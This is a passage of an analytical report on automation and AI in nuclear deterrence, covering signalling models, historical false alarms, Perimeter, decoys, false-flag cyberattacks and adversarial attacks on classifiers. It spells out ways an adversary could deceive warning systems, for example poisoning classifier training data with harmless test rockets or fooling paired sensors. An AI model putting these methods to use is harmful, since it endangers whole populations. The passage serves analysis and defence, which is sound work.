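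Brack's initial belief depends partly on Arden's circumstances. Horowitz and colleagues expect states that doubt their ability to retaliate after a first strike to accept riskier automation, so the claim would be more believable from a state with a small, vulnerable arsenal. But Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, stresses that leaders want to keep control over escalation, which gives a rival reason to suspect a bluff.

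Horowitz also describes periods of hype, when people think a technology works better than it does, and later "trust gaps", when they underrate it. He is mainly concerned with militaries that use the technology, but their rivals could make the same mistakes. Brack might believe in a machine that barely works during a period of hype, or dismiss one that works well during a trust gap and so trigger it.

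### Why a software commitment is hard to prove

A state that automates retaliation but cannot prove it gives up flexibility without gaining the credibility that was supposed to make up for the loss. In the game of Chicken, a driver can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. Horowitz and colleagues, who take this image from Kahn, compare the state to a driver who tears out the wheel but cannot throw it out, so that he can no longer swerve but the other driver still expects him to.

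Automation runs on software, whose effects are hard to demonstrate before a crisis. Even if Arden let inspectors read every line of its code, it could change the code after they left. It could publish a digital fingerprint, a short number computed from the code that would almost certainly change if the code did. A matching fingerprint would show that a particular file was unchanged, but not that the file controlled the missiles.

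Arden would also have to prove that its leaders had no way to stop the machine. An override could be a few lines of code, a maintenance password, or an officer who can cut the power. Even if inspectors found none, they could not be sure that the commitment was real.

A demonstration has similar weaknesses. Arden could simulate an attack and let the machine launch an unarmed rocket, but a hidden operator could launch it instead. Even a genuine test would show only that the machine can fire when nobody interferes, while Brack wants to know whether Arden's leaders would interfere in a real crisis.

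Arden may not need complete proof. In the earlier example, a 36 per cent belief in the system was enough to hold Brack to the smallest provocation, and visible sensors, bunkers and rockets might create that much belief. But Arden then has a reason to build the visible parts and secretly keep an off switch, since it would get the same deterrence with less danger. Brack can work this out too, so it will be more suspicious of what it sees.

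### Fixing the signalling rule in advance

Brack may also doubt whether Arden's leaders would fight at all. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) examines how a defender should reveal its resolve when its leaders still decide whether to fight. In the model, the defender holds a prize that a challenger wants. The defender is resolute if it would rather fight than give up the prize, and irresolute otherwise. Only the defender knows whether it is resolute, and only the challenger knows how much it values the prize. Before the challenger decides whether to attack, the defender can visibly spend money, for example on a military exercise.

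In this example, the defender is Arden, and the values come from one of the paper's illustrations. The prize is worth 3 to a resolute Arden and 0.8 to an irresolute one. A challenger who is sure that Arden would fight holds back two-thirds of the time, and one who is sure that Arden would yield always attacks. If an irresolute Arden could pass as resolute, it would keep the prize two-thirds of the time, which is worth about 0.53 to it. A resolute Arden therefore has to spend at least that much to make imitation unprofitable.

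Signalling costs Arden less if it can commit to a public rule before it learns how resolute it will be. The rule sets what Arden will spend in each case, so an irresolute Arden cannot imitate a resolute one. The spending then only has to be noticeable, and 0.1 is enough in this example. If Arden is more likely than not to be resolute, the cheapest rule is to spend nothing when resolute and 0.1 when irresolute. Spending then reveals weakness, but the challenger will understand this only if it knows the rule.

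Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated algorithms could provide this commitment. Software would assess the state's resolve and carry out the matching action, perhaps using up ammunition without hurting anyone. This would automate the signal but leave the decision about war to people. They see a partial precedent in DEFCON, the American system of alert levels, which links threat levels to visible and costly preparations. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said the Soviets would notice at once if the United States lowered its alert, and that the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts.

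Arden could instead tie its hands by accepting a penalty that applies only if it backs down. The table compares the methods when Arden has an 80 per cent chance of being resolute, using the paper's formulas with the same values and two sizes of penalty.

| How Arden signals | Arden's average result | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Spends money with no fixed rule | 1.25 | 27% |
| Spends money under a fixed rule | 1.66 | 27% |
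| Accepts a penalty of 1.1 for backing down | 1.72 | 33% |
| Accepts a penalty of 0.6 for backing down | 1.17 | 46% |

The large penalty gives Arden the best result on average because even an irresolute Arden would rather fight than incur it, but this also leads to more wars. The small penalty is too weak to prevent bluffing. An irresolute Arden accepts it about nine times in ten, hoping nobody will attack. Challengers know this, so they test Arden more often and sometimes find that it is resolute. Sawada and colleagues find that when a state can't create a large enough penalty, a fixed signalling rule is better for the defender and leads to fewer wars.

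The fixed rule depends on a software commitment that is difficult to prove. Under the cheapest rule, an irresolute Arden is supposed to spend 0.1 and then lose the prize. If it secretly overrode the software and spent nothing, it could expect to gain 0.53, so a challenger who suspected an override would have good reason to test Arden. Sawada and colleagues do not model rules that a defender can sometimes break, which they leave to future research. Their model also assumes that the defender learns its own resolve exactly, whereas an algorithm would need some way to measure whether leaders were willing to fight.

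### Claims that nobody can check

*Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that cannot prove its claims about how well it can retaliate. An earlier working paper, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019), sets out the model in detail. The defender's ability to retaliate is either strong or weak, and it can claim either without penalty. The attacker hears the claim and decides whether to attack. The defender then sees imperfect evidence of an attack and decides whether to retaliate. It recovers part of its loss if the attack was real, and is penalized if it retaliates when there was no attack.

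The defender can't always be truthful in this model, because if the attacker believed every claim, a strong or a weak defender would gain by lying. The attacker may ignore what the defender says. Under some conditions, though, claims carry partial information, because strong defenders always claim to be strong, while weak ones sometimes claim to be strong and sometimes admit weakness. In one example, the chance of an attack is 72 per cent in this equilibrium, compared with 77 per cent in one where claims carry no information.

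By the paper's formulas, the attacker strikes 87 per cent of the time after the defender claims to be strong, but only 41 per cent of the time after it admits to being weak. A defender that has claimed strength retaliates whatever the evidence shows, so the attacker can't avoid punishment by holding back. After admitting weakness, the defender retaliates only when the evidence points to an attack, which gives the attacker a reason to refrain. The owner of an automated system could weaken deterrence in the same way by boasting that it will retaliate after every alarm.

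In another example, the defender does slightly better by attracting attacks, which Welburn and colleagues call "anti-deterrence". Its signals raise the chance of an attack from 26 to 73 per cent, but its average result improves from −0.260 to −0.249. It retaliates by mistake less often, and more of the attacks come when it is strong and can respond effectively. The result offers little guidance for nuclear forces, because it relies on a strong defender recovering 90 per cent of its loss by retaliating. Retaliation might do that by stopping a cyberattack in progress, but nuclear retaliation cannot restore a destroyed city.

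The model has only one attacker, so the defender can't retaliate against the wrong state. The same numbers can also produce several equilibria, and the paper does not explain how the two sides would reach the one in which signals help. That equilibrium requires fairly good evidence about attacks and not too many strong defenders. Even then, the attacker still attacks sometimes.

### Does ambiguity strengthen deterrence?

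The argument for ambiguity is that an adversary who does not know the threshold for retaliation will stay well below it. The US Air Force gives this reason for keeping nuclear policy vague, and the hidden-threshold example supports it. Horowitz and colleagues add that a state facing an enemy with stronger conventional forces might automate more of its nuclear command system to create such doubt. An enemy unsure of exactly what would trigger a launch might limit the size or targets of its attack.

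Critics reply that an adversary may draw the wrong conclusion from the same doubt. Brack might treat silence as permission, or assume that Arden would never accept the risks of automation. Horowitz and colleagues count this second danger among the lessons of Perimeter, because governments see the purpose of automation differently and so may misjudge the risks that others will accept. Similarly, according to the War on the Rocks article, secrecy and unclear thresholds in cyberspace fit poorly with theories of deterrence that depend on clear signals.

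Horowitz writes that the use of AI in nuclear systems is at too early a stage to assess its effect on stability empirically, so there is little evidence to settle the matter. But part of the disagreement comes from treating all ambiguity as the same. In the example, Arden gains by hiding the exact threshold only if Brack knows the range it lies in, so Arden should publish the range and explain what kinds of act fall inside it. Hiding the range as well makes a disastrous misjudgement more likely and may not make Brack more cautious.

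Even a published range is more dangerous with a machine than with a president, who could wait for an explanation if a Brack commander exceeded his orders. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises a talk on how autonomous weapons could affect deterrence through greater speed and reduced human control. Here, the speed leaves Brack no time to explain, and without human control nobody can accept the explanation. The range also has to start at acts serious enough that Arden would accept a nuclear war over them. Brack can therefore carry out many lesser provocations without triggering the machine, so Arden needs conventional forces and leaders who can respond to them.

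## The record of deployed systems: false alarms, Perimeter and deliberate deception

Nuclear warning systems have often reported attacks that were not happening, and no state is known to have launched a weapon in response. The best evidence about why comes from the United States, where two senators, government auditors and the Defense Secretary examined the same failures. Accounts of the Soviet and Russian cases rely mostly on what officers said years later.

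Around 1980, American officers evaluated doubtful signals in conferences between command posts, which had three levels. Duty officers held a missile display conference to evaluate a detection. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people and started steps to help forces survive. A missile attack conference would have included the President. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979, and 78 more about detections that might have threatened North America. Two threat assessment conferences took place that year, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

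Real objects set off some of these alarms. In October 1979, a coastal radar tracked a spent rocket falling out of orbit and generated a false report of a submarine missile launch. In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one appeared to be heading for the United States. The most frightening alarms, though, came from the computers.

### The simulated attack of November 1979

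On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that it looked like an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It was realistic because software had generated it to test NORAD's computers. The test data had somehow reached the live displays.

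NORAD launched ten fighters, and the President's airborne command post took off without him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Six minutes later, the satellites had still not confirmed any missiles, and the alarm ended.

The check worked because the false data entered the system after the sensors. The satellites and radars were still reporting normally, so officers could compare the sensor data with what the screens showed. An adversary who also fed the same simulation to the sensors would have defeated that comparison.

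The cause is only partly known. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD's commander later acknowledged nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but was refused the money. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the congressional auditor GAO, records that NORAD got a separate $16 million test facility after the alarm.

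Five days after the alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials replied that his message was inaccurate and that their forces were under reliable control. After the next alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and start a chain reaction. A US defence official said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

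### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but SAC still sent its crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

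In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave Carter a timed account of the false alarm. After six minutes, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve, the display at the Pentagon's command centre, which had been showing none, showed 200. It then indicated that 220 land-based missiles had already landed. The threat assessment conference ended after 32 minutes.

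The fault was in a chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages to other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. The chip began randomly replacing some of those zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed an attack.

Hart and Goldwater found that officers dismissed the warning within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different things. An airborne command post in the Pacific still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the conference had already started the procedure.

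Engineers then changed a program to catch the error if it came back. On 6 June the fault recurred while NORAD was running the system in the same configuration to find the cause. The new program did not stop the false messages, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This alert lasted 17 minutes. GAO lists it as another threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that officers kept it from reaching that level.

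Sources also disagree about the date of the best-known story from these alarms. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at three in the morning by a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles. A second call reported 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the President when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive placed this in November 1979. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began in the middle of the night in Washington and its false counts were made of twos and zeros. However, the figure of 250 does not fit that pattern, so the date remains unsettled.

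NORAD stopped using the format of a real warning for its test messages and installed a display showing what it was sending to others. SAC's duty officers were told to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data under most conditions before alerting crews. These repairs were sensible but addressed faults that had already occurred. GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events at NORAD had not stopped.

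Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. They also asked whether officers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first, since some confusion persisted even after everyone knew the warning was false. An attacker might exploit this by feeding obviously false data into the system just before a strike. Brown had a similar longer-term concern, and told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real one.

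Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these cases, was less reassured than Brown by the human safeguards. In June 1980, the sensors detected no launches and nobody was expecting war. Sagan pointed out that officers might have been more likely to believe the warnings on their screens if the Soviets had tested a missile at the time, or if there had been a serious political crisis.

### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

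The Soviet alarm came at a worse time, because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that month and leaders in Moscow feared new American missiles in Europe. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes a secret American review of the period, written in 1990, which concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

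Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the satellite warning centre near Moscow reported the launch of an American missile, and then of four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Ground radars later detected no missiles. Soviet investigators blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which from the satellite's angle looked like missile plumes.

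Petrov later said that he doubted the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles and knew the satellite system was new and unreliable, but that he was not certain he was right. No official inquiry into the alarm is public, so outsiders rely on Petrov's interviews and the memoirs of his commander, Yuri Votintsev, all from the 1990s or later. The alarm is well established, but the account of Petrov's reasoning depends on his memory.

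This case is good evidence that a person can use knowledge missing from a machine's rule. After the satellite computer assessed the light as a missile, Petrov considered whether the whole situation looked like a war. An automated system that launched on the computer's assessment alone would have made a terrible mistake.

The Petrov incident is weaker evidence that people are generally safer than machines. A machine that waited for radar confirmation would also have rejected the warning. Petrov had engineering training and knew the system's faults, and another officer might have followed the computer. He also had no authority to launch. If he had passed the warning on as real, his superiors would still have had to believe it, the radars would still have shown nothing, and the leadership would have had to order a launch. The popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war therefore goes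 further than the evidence.

Petrov's reasoning could also help an attacker who knew about it. If officers expect a real attack to be massive, a strike with a few missiles against the leadership might pass as a malfunction for several minutes.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the aurora. It looked to Russian radar operators like a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch beforehand, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

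The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket's path soon showed that it was not heading for Russia, and it came down in the sea. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) knew of no other false alarm in which an American or Russian leader had explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response. Some analysts see the episode as a serious near miss, while others suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated it for political effect and that the alert was closer to routine.

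A second kind of sensor might not have ended this alarm, because there really was a rocket. The operators had to work out where it was going, which took several of the few minutes they had. The case shows how a state could use test launches to pressure a warning system, as Brack did to Arden, and then call each launch scientific. Advance notice makes this harder, but only if the message reaches the people watching the radar.

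### How Perimeter works

In all these cases, the machines only gave warning. Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, passes on an order to retaliate when the usual leaders cannot. Most accounts describe the same main steps but differ on how much of the process is automatic.

| Step | What most accounts describe | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | The system is normally off, and a senior leader or military official switches it on in a crisis | Who may do so, and whether it is ever on in peacetime |
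| Sensors | Instruments look for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of nuclear explosions | How many sensors there are and what readings they require |
| Contact test | The system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work | How long it waits, and what happens if only some links fail |
| People | If the links are dead, launch authority passes to a few officers in a deep bunker | Whether their approval is always necessary |
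| Command missiles | Rockets fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving weapons | How many are ready now, and which forces can receive the orders |

Valery Yarynich, who helped develop Perimeter, described the contact test in more detail. If the sensors found signs of an attack but the links still worked, the system would wait, probably for fifteen minutes to an hour. If no more signs appeared, it would shut down, on the assumption that officials who could order retaliation were alive. If the links went dead, it would pass the decision to whoever was on duty in the bunker.

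The command missiles are the best-documented part of Perimeter, because the Soviet Union tested them in flight from 1979. The system entered service in January 1985. The role of people is much less certain. In interviews in the early 1990s, General Varfolomei Korobushin described a system that would launch everything automatically. General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, agreed that they had rejected it. Vitaly Katayev, a Party official, said a system was operating but people had to switch it on.

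These accounts may describe two different designs, a fully automatic one that the Soviets rejected and a semi-automatic one they built. That would fit Yarynich's description and most later research, though no public Soviet document settles the question.

Perimeter's present state is also uncertain. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on duty. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, warned that it might become ineffective if American intermediate-range missiles returned to Europe. In 2012 the National Security Archive accepted that the system might have operated as late as the early 1990s, but thought only Russian declassification could show what had happened to it since.

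### Could Perimeter make a leader less hasty?

Yarynich explained how Perimeter was supposed to relieve the pressure on Soviet leaders. A leader who received an unclear warning could switch the system on and wait. If the warning was false, nothing would happen. If it was real and the leader died, someone would still retaliate. This is a strong argument, since most warnings of attack are false.

Perimeter can relieve the pressure to launch on warning only if the leader believes that its sensors, bunker and command missiles would survive an attack, and that enough weapons would remain to receive the launch order. It does not protect missiles in their silos, so a leader who wanted to fire those missiles before losing them would feel as much pressure to launch on warning as he would without Perimeter.

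Perimeter also replaces one kind of error with another. Because it is designed to detect nuclear explosions, sunlight on clouds or a research rocket could not satisfy its conditions, but a single nuclear explosion set off by terrorists might if communications also failed. The officers in the bunker would then be the last check, with no contact with anyone who could tell them what had happened.

Because Perimeter was secret, it could not deter the United States. But only Soviet leaders had to know about it for this purpose, and secrecy may have protected the bunker and the radio links from American attack.

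In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, in an online quarrel with President Trump. On 1 August, Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. Mentioning the system gained Russia no visible concession, though one exchange of posts is weak evidence about deterrence.

### Decoys and false radar targets

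No adversary is publicly known to have deliberately caused a nuclear warning system to falsely report a missile attack. But armed forces have often deceived air defences, which must also decide quickly whether an object on a screen is dangerous.

Gene Poteat, a former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) engineer, described an early example called Palladium, a project that sent false echoes to Soviet-built radars in the early 1960s. Operators could make an aircraft seem to approach Cuba and then vanish. In one operation, a submarine released metal-covered balloons of different sizes while the false aircraft kept the radar crews busy. By listening to the crews' communications, the Americans learned the smallest object that the radars could detect. They aimed to do this without setting off a fight, although Cuban fighters did take off to intercept the imaginary aircraft.

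Other decoys are meant to make defenders switch on their radars or fire. On 9 June 1982, Israel flew drones towards Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. The Syrians turned on their radars and fired at some of the drones, which revealed the batteries' positions and used up missiles. Israeli aircraft and rockets then destroyed most of the nineteen batteries within hours. American forces used target drones in a similar way against Iraq in 1991. In 2020, Azerbaijan sent old, unpiloted An-2 biplanes over Armenian positions to find the air defences.

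Both sides have used decoys in Ukraine. Ukrainian officials told the *Washington Post* in August 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, though Ukraine had an interest in reporting a high number. Ukraine has also used American MALD missiles, which imitate the radar signature of aircraft. Since 2024, Russia has sent many cheap Gerbera drones, most without explosives, alongside its armed ones.

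Decoys work even if the defender knows many of the targets are harmless. Suppose Arden has 40 interceptors, each of which stops one drone. If Brack sends 20 armed drones, Arden can stop them all. If Brack adds 40 decoys that look the same, Arden can stop only 40 of the 60, and an average of about seven armed drones get through. Arden could hold fire until it identified each drone, but Brack would then gain by making armed drones look like decoys.

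Decoys can test political limits too. In September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and Polish and allied forces shot some of them down. Many of those recovered were unarmed Gerbera decoys. Poland called the incursion deliberate, while Russia denied intending to strike Polish targets. Either way, Russia could watch how quickly the defenders reacted and which drones they shot at. An automated defence would reveal even more, because it follows the same rule each time.

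These cases can't show how often nuclear warning systems would be fooled. An air-defence crew can waste a missile on a decoy and carry on, so it has good reason to fire when in doubt, while a nuclear force has very good reason to wait. But the Syrian batteries and the Cuban radars show that an adversary may benefit from a response even when the system correctly detects an object or a signal.

### Cyberattacks made to look like someone else's

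During the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea on 9 February 2018, malicious software known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Games' computer networks, affecting the website, wireless internet and ticketing. Parts of the software resembled the work of Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea.

Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that someone had copied one of these clues from earlier Lazarus software. The clue, a hidden record of the tools used to build the program, matched the Lazarus software exactly but did not match the program's actual code. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and others, and said the attackers had imitated Lazarus on purpose. Russia denied involvement. The technical evidence of forgery is strong and public, but some of the evidence for Russian responsibility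 remains secret.

An automated system that retaliated against the state the code pointed to could have struck North Korea within minutes. Exposing the forgery took weeks, and the criminal charges took more than two and a half years. Kaspersky's evidence also shows why a closer match to a known enemy should not always make a defender more confident.

Attackers have also posed as other groups. In April 2015, a group calling itself the CyberCaliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted Islamist propaganda. French investigators later linked the attack to Russian hackers.

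Evidence can be misleading even when nobody has forged it. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers, partly through servers in the Middle East. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. The timing and route were enough to suggest the wrong culprit, and a fast automated system would have the same kinds of evidence.

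### How likely is a mistaken launch?

Barrett and colleagues used the history of false alarms to estimate the annual probability that the United States or Russia would launch because it mistakenly believed it was under attack. Their model multiplies the rate of false alarms by the chance that an alarm reaches the leaders and by the chance that they then launch. It adds the results for different kinds of alarm, in quiet times and in crises.

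Each input is a range. For false alarms, they used American figures from 1977 to 1983, which Marsh (1985) had helped to compile in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*. There were between 43 and 255 display conferences a year, and either none or two threat assessment conferences. They assumed that Russian rates were the same. They put the chance of a US–Russian crisis at between 0 and 6 per cent a year, most likely 2 per cent, and assumed that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days.

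A shorter decision time also leaves more alarms unresolved. In the model, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is e^(−w/y), where w is the decision time and y is the average time needed to resolve an alarm. If y were two minutes, about 0.4 per cent of alarms would remain unresolved after eleven minutes and 37 per cent after two. For missiles launched from a submarine close to the coast, the decision time may be practically zero.

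The hardest inputs to estimate are the probabilities of events that have never happened. If something has occurred in none of n cases, the model assigns it an average probability of 1/(n + 2). Only one false alarm is known to have reached a leader as a possible attack, and Yeltsin did not launch, so n is 1 and the estimated chance of launching next time is one in three. That figure comes almost entirely from the lack of evidence, which Barrett and colleagues acknowledge is the weakest part of their approach.

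| Assumption | Median annual probability | Mean | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch at any time | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02–7% |
| Leaders might launch only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001–5% |

Over fifty years, the range in the first row amounts to a total risk of between about 1 per cent and about 97 per cent, so it is a mistake to quote the mean as if it were a measurement. Comparisons within the model are more useful. Crises account for about half of the average risk, although the model's inputs imply that the two countries would be in a crisis on only about one day in 640. In the model, a crisis day is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary one.

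One reason is that NORAD needed less sensor evidence to believe a warning in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, the intelligence already points to an attack, so one false sensor reading could be enough. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis as a sign of attack. A third party who worsened a crisis and disabled one sensor might therefore do more damage than one who faked a missile track in peacetime.

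The model also gives rough estimates of how much two measures might reduce the risk. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed that the other had done so, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. If each took its forces off alert half the time, without the other being able to tell when, the risk would fall to 0.5 per cent.

Barrett and colleagues treat false alarms as random and assume that terrorists do not time an attack to coincide with a crisis. An intelligent adversary would choose when to act, so their figures may understate the danger from deliberate deception. But they acknowledge that their estimates of how often crises and nuclear terrorism occur are probably too high.

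### What the record leaves out

Very few serious alarms are public. The four American threat assessment conferences that Hart and Goldwater list and the alarms of 1983 and 1995 make six. If each had carried a 10 per cent chance of a mistaken launch, the chance of all six ending safely would still have been 53 per cent.

The number of false alarms depends on how they are defined. Marsh objected that other researchers had counted every display conference about a possible threat as a false alarm, which made the danger seem to grow quickly. She attributed much of the increase in conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules about when to call one.

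Secrecy reduces the sample of known false alarms. In his memo to Carter, Brown promised to be "brutally honest internally" but wanted as little publicity as possible for the repairs. He also mentioned a six-second false alarm on 28 May 1980 that outsiders did not learn about for decades. According to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. Russia has published much less, and other nuclear states almost nothing.

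The record also suffers from survival bias. People can study the alarms of 1979 to 1995 only because none of them led to a nuclear war. If one had, there might be no archive and few historians, so any surviving record would look reassuring even if the systems had been very dangerous. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without such a war rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, an annual risk above about 8 per cent. A risk below that limit could still be higher than any government would knowingly accept.

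The evidence on deception has the opposite fault, because it includes only deceptions that someone eventually exposed. A completely successful false-flag attack would appear in the record as an attack by the state it framed.

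## Tests of AI systems: deceived classifiers and language models in simulated crises

The false alarms of 1979 to 1995 came from test data, a faulty chip, sunlight and a research rocket, none of which was meant to deceive. Laboratory tests can show what happens when someone tries to deceive a system. Researchers have tested classifiers, which could sort data from warning sensors, and language models, which could assess a crisis and recommend a response.

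### How an adversary misleads a trained classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as missiles and aircraft. Its developers show it labelled examples and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. The finished classifier relies on whatever patterns separated those examples, which may not be the ones a radar officer would use. An adversarial input is one chosen because it makes the classifier give a wrong answer.

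Suppose a classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and reports a missile if the total is above zero. Brightness runs from 0 to 1. Random noise that changes each pixel by 0.01 mostly cancels out and typically moves the total by about 0.1. An adversary who knows the weights can brighten the pixels with positive weights and darken the others by the same 0.01, which moves the total by 10. A person would not notice either change, but the adversary's moves the total a hundred times as far.

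A test with random noise or bad weather is therefore a poor guide to how a classifier performs against an opponent. Modern classifiers are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but many small changes can still add up similarly. An adversary in the field can't adjust every pixel of somebody else's satellite image, so physical attacks usually make a large change to a small part of the scene, for example by putting a printed patch on a vehicle.

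Data poisoning means corrupting the examples a classifier learns from. Suppose Arden retrains its warning software every year on the launches its sensors have recorded. Brack fires dozens of harmless test rockets that share an unusual feature, and Arden's analysts correctly label them harmless. The software may learn to treat any launch with that feature as harmless, and Brack can then give the missiles in a real attack the same feature. Arden's usual tests would miss the problem, because the software would still recognise attacks that lacked the feature.

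Training data is easier to poison when examples are rare, because a few dozen launches can then make up much of it. No sensor has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack, so developers have to rely on test launches, space launches and simulations. If a classifier detects all of 100 simulated attacks, developers can be 95 per cent confident that it would miss no more than about 3 per cent of similar attacks, but the result doesn't cover other kinds of attack, which an adversary will look for.

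False-alarm rates are also hard to test. To show with the same confidence that a classifier gives no more than one false alarm in 100,000 days, Arden would need about 300,000 days (820 years) without one. Developers can simulate quiet days too, but a simulation contains only the disturbances its developers thought of, and they might not have thought of sunlit clouds like those that caused the 1983 false alarm.

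### Attacks on radar and aerial images

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes collected by a moving aircraft or satellite, and militaries use software to identify the objects in the image. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates an attack on such software. The attacker has a fixed number of radar reflectors to place in the scene and usually does not know the radar's viewing angle. The table gives the share of cases in which the software misidentified an object.

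| The attacker's method | Software fooled |
|---|---|
| Random placement | 7.4% |
| Chosen placement, viewing angle unknown | 69.1% |
| Chosen placement, based on a few sample views 90° apart | 37.0% |
| Chosen placement, viewing angle known | 99.2% |

The difference between 7.4 and 69.1 per cent shows that clutter alone rarely fools the software, and that the attacker succeeds by choosing where to put the reflectors. But he needs to know the software to do this, and *SAIPAS* leaves stronger attacks on models the attacker doesn't know to future work. The results also come from a physical simulation rather than a test with real reflectors and radar.

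It is less clear how well attacks on aerial photographs would work in the physical world. *ARMOR* (2026) argues that patches seen from above should transfer easily, because objects are less likely to block the view and changes in camera angle matter less. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) treats this as an open question and tests it on real aerial images. Long distances, haze, and changes in light and angle alter what the camera records, which favours a defender whose cameras the attacker has never been able to study.

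*ARMOR* describes a way to train detectors to resist patches when there are few aerial examples to learn from. This shortage is common because developers usually start from detectors trained on ground-level pictures. The method improved robustness by up to 0.32 on the paper's measure. Such training can make an attack harder, but it protects best against the kinds of attack the developers anticipated.

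### Fooling one sensor and fooling a warning system

None of these studies tested missile warning, and a patch on a roof cannot imitate the heat and movement of a rising rocket. A real rocket may be the most convincing imitation of a missile attack, like the one from Norway that alarmed Russian radar crews in 1995.

Image classifiers could have more influence on the intelligence that surrounds a warning. If satellite pictures seem to show Brack's mobile launchers leaving their bases, Arden may conclude that an attack is near. Under the NORAD rule that Blair described, that conclusion and one false sensor reading would be enough for high confidence. Shanahan warns that language models and image-recognition models such as those in Project Maven, an American military AI programme, can shape nuclear decisions from outside NC3. Leaders may then have false confidence in the information they receive.

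How many sensors an adversary has to fool depends on whether it wants to fake an attack or hide one. Suppose Arden's rule requires two classifiers to agree that an attack is under way, and Brack can fool either one 69 per cent of the time, a figure borrowed from the radar simulation for illustration. If Brack tries to fake an attack by deceiving only one classifier, and the other gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, Brack succeeds in about 3 per cent of attempts. If it targets both and their errors are independent, it succeeds in 48 per cent. If it uses a single trick that fools either both or neither, it succeeds in 69 per cent. To hide a real attack, Brack needs to fool only one classifier, so it succeeds at least 69 per cent of the time.

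Classifiers trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, so a second sensor running the same software may add little protection. Arden would do better to pair a classifier with a check that doesn't use machine learning, such as whether the reported track is physically possible for a missile.

### How Payne's simulated crises worked

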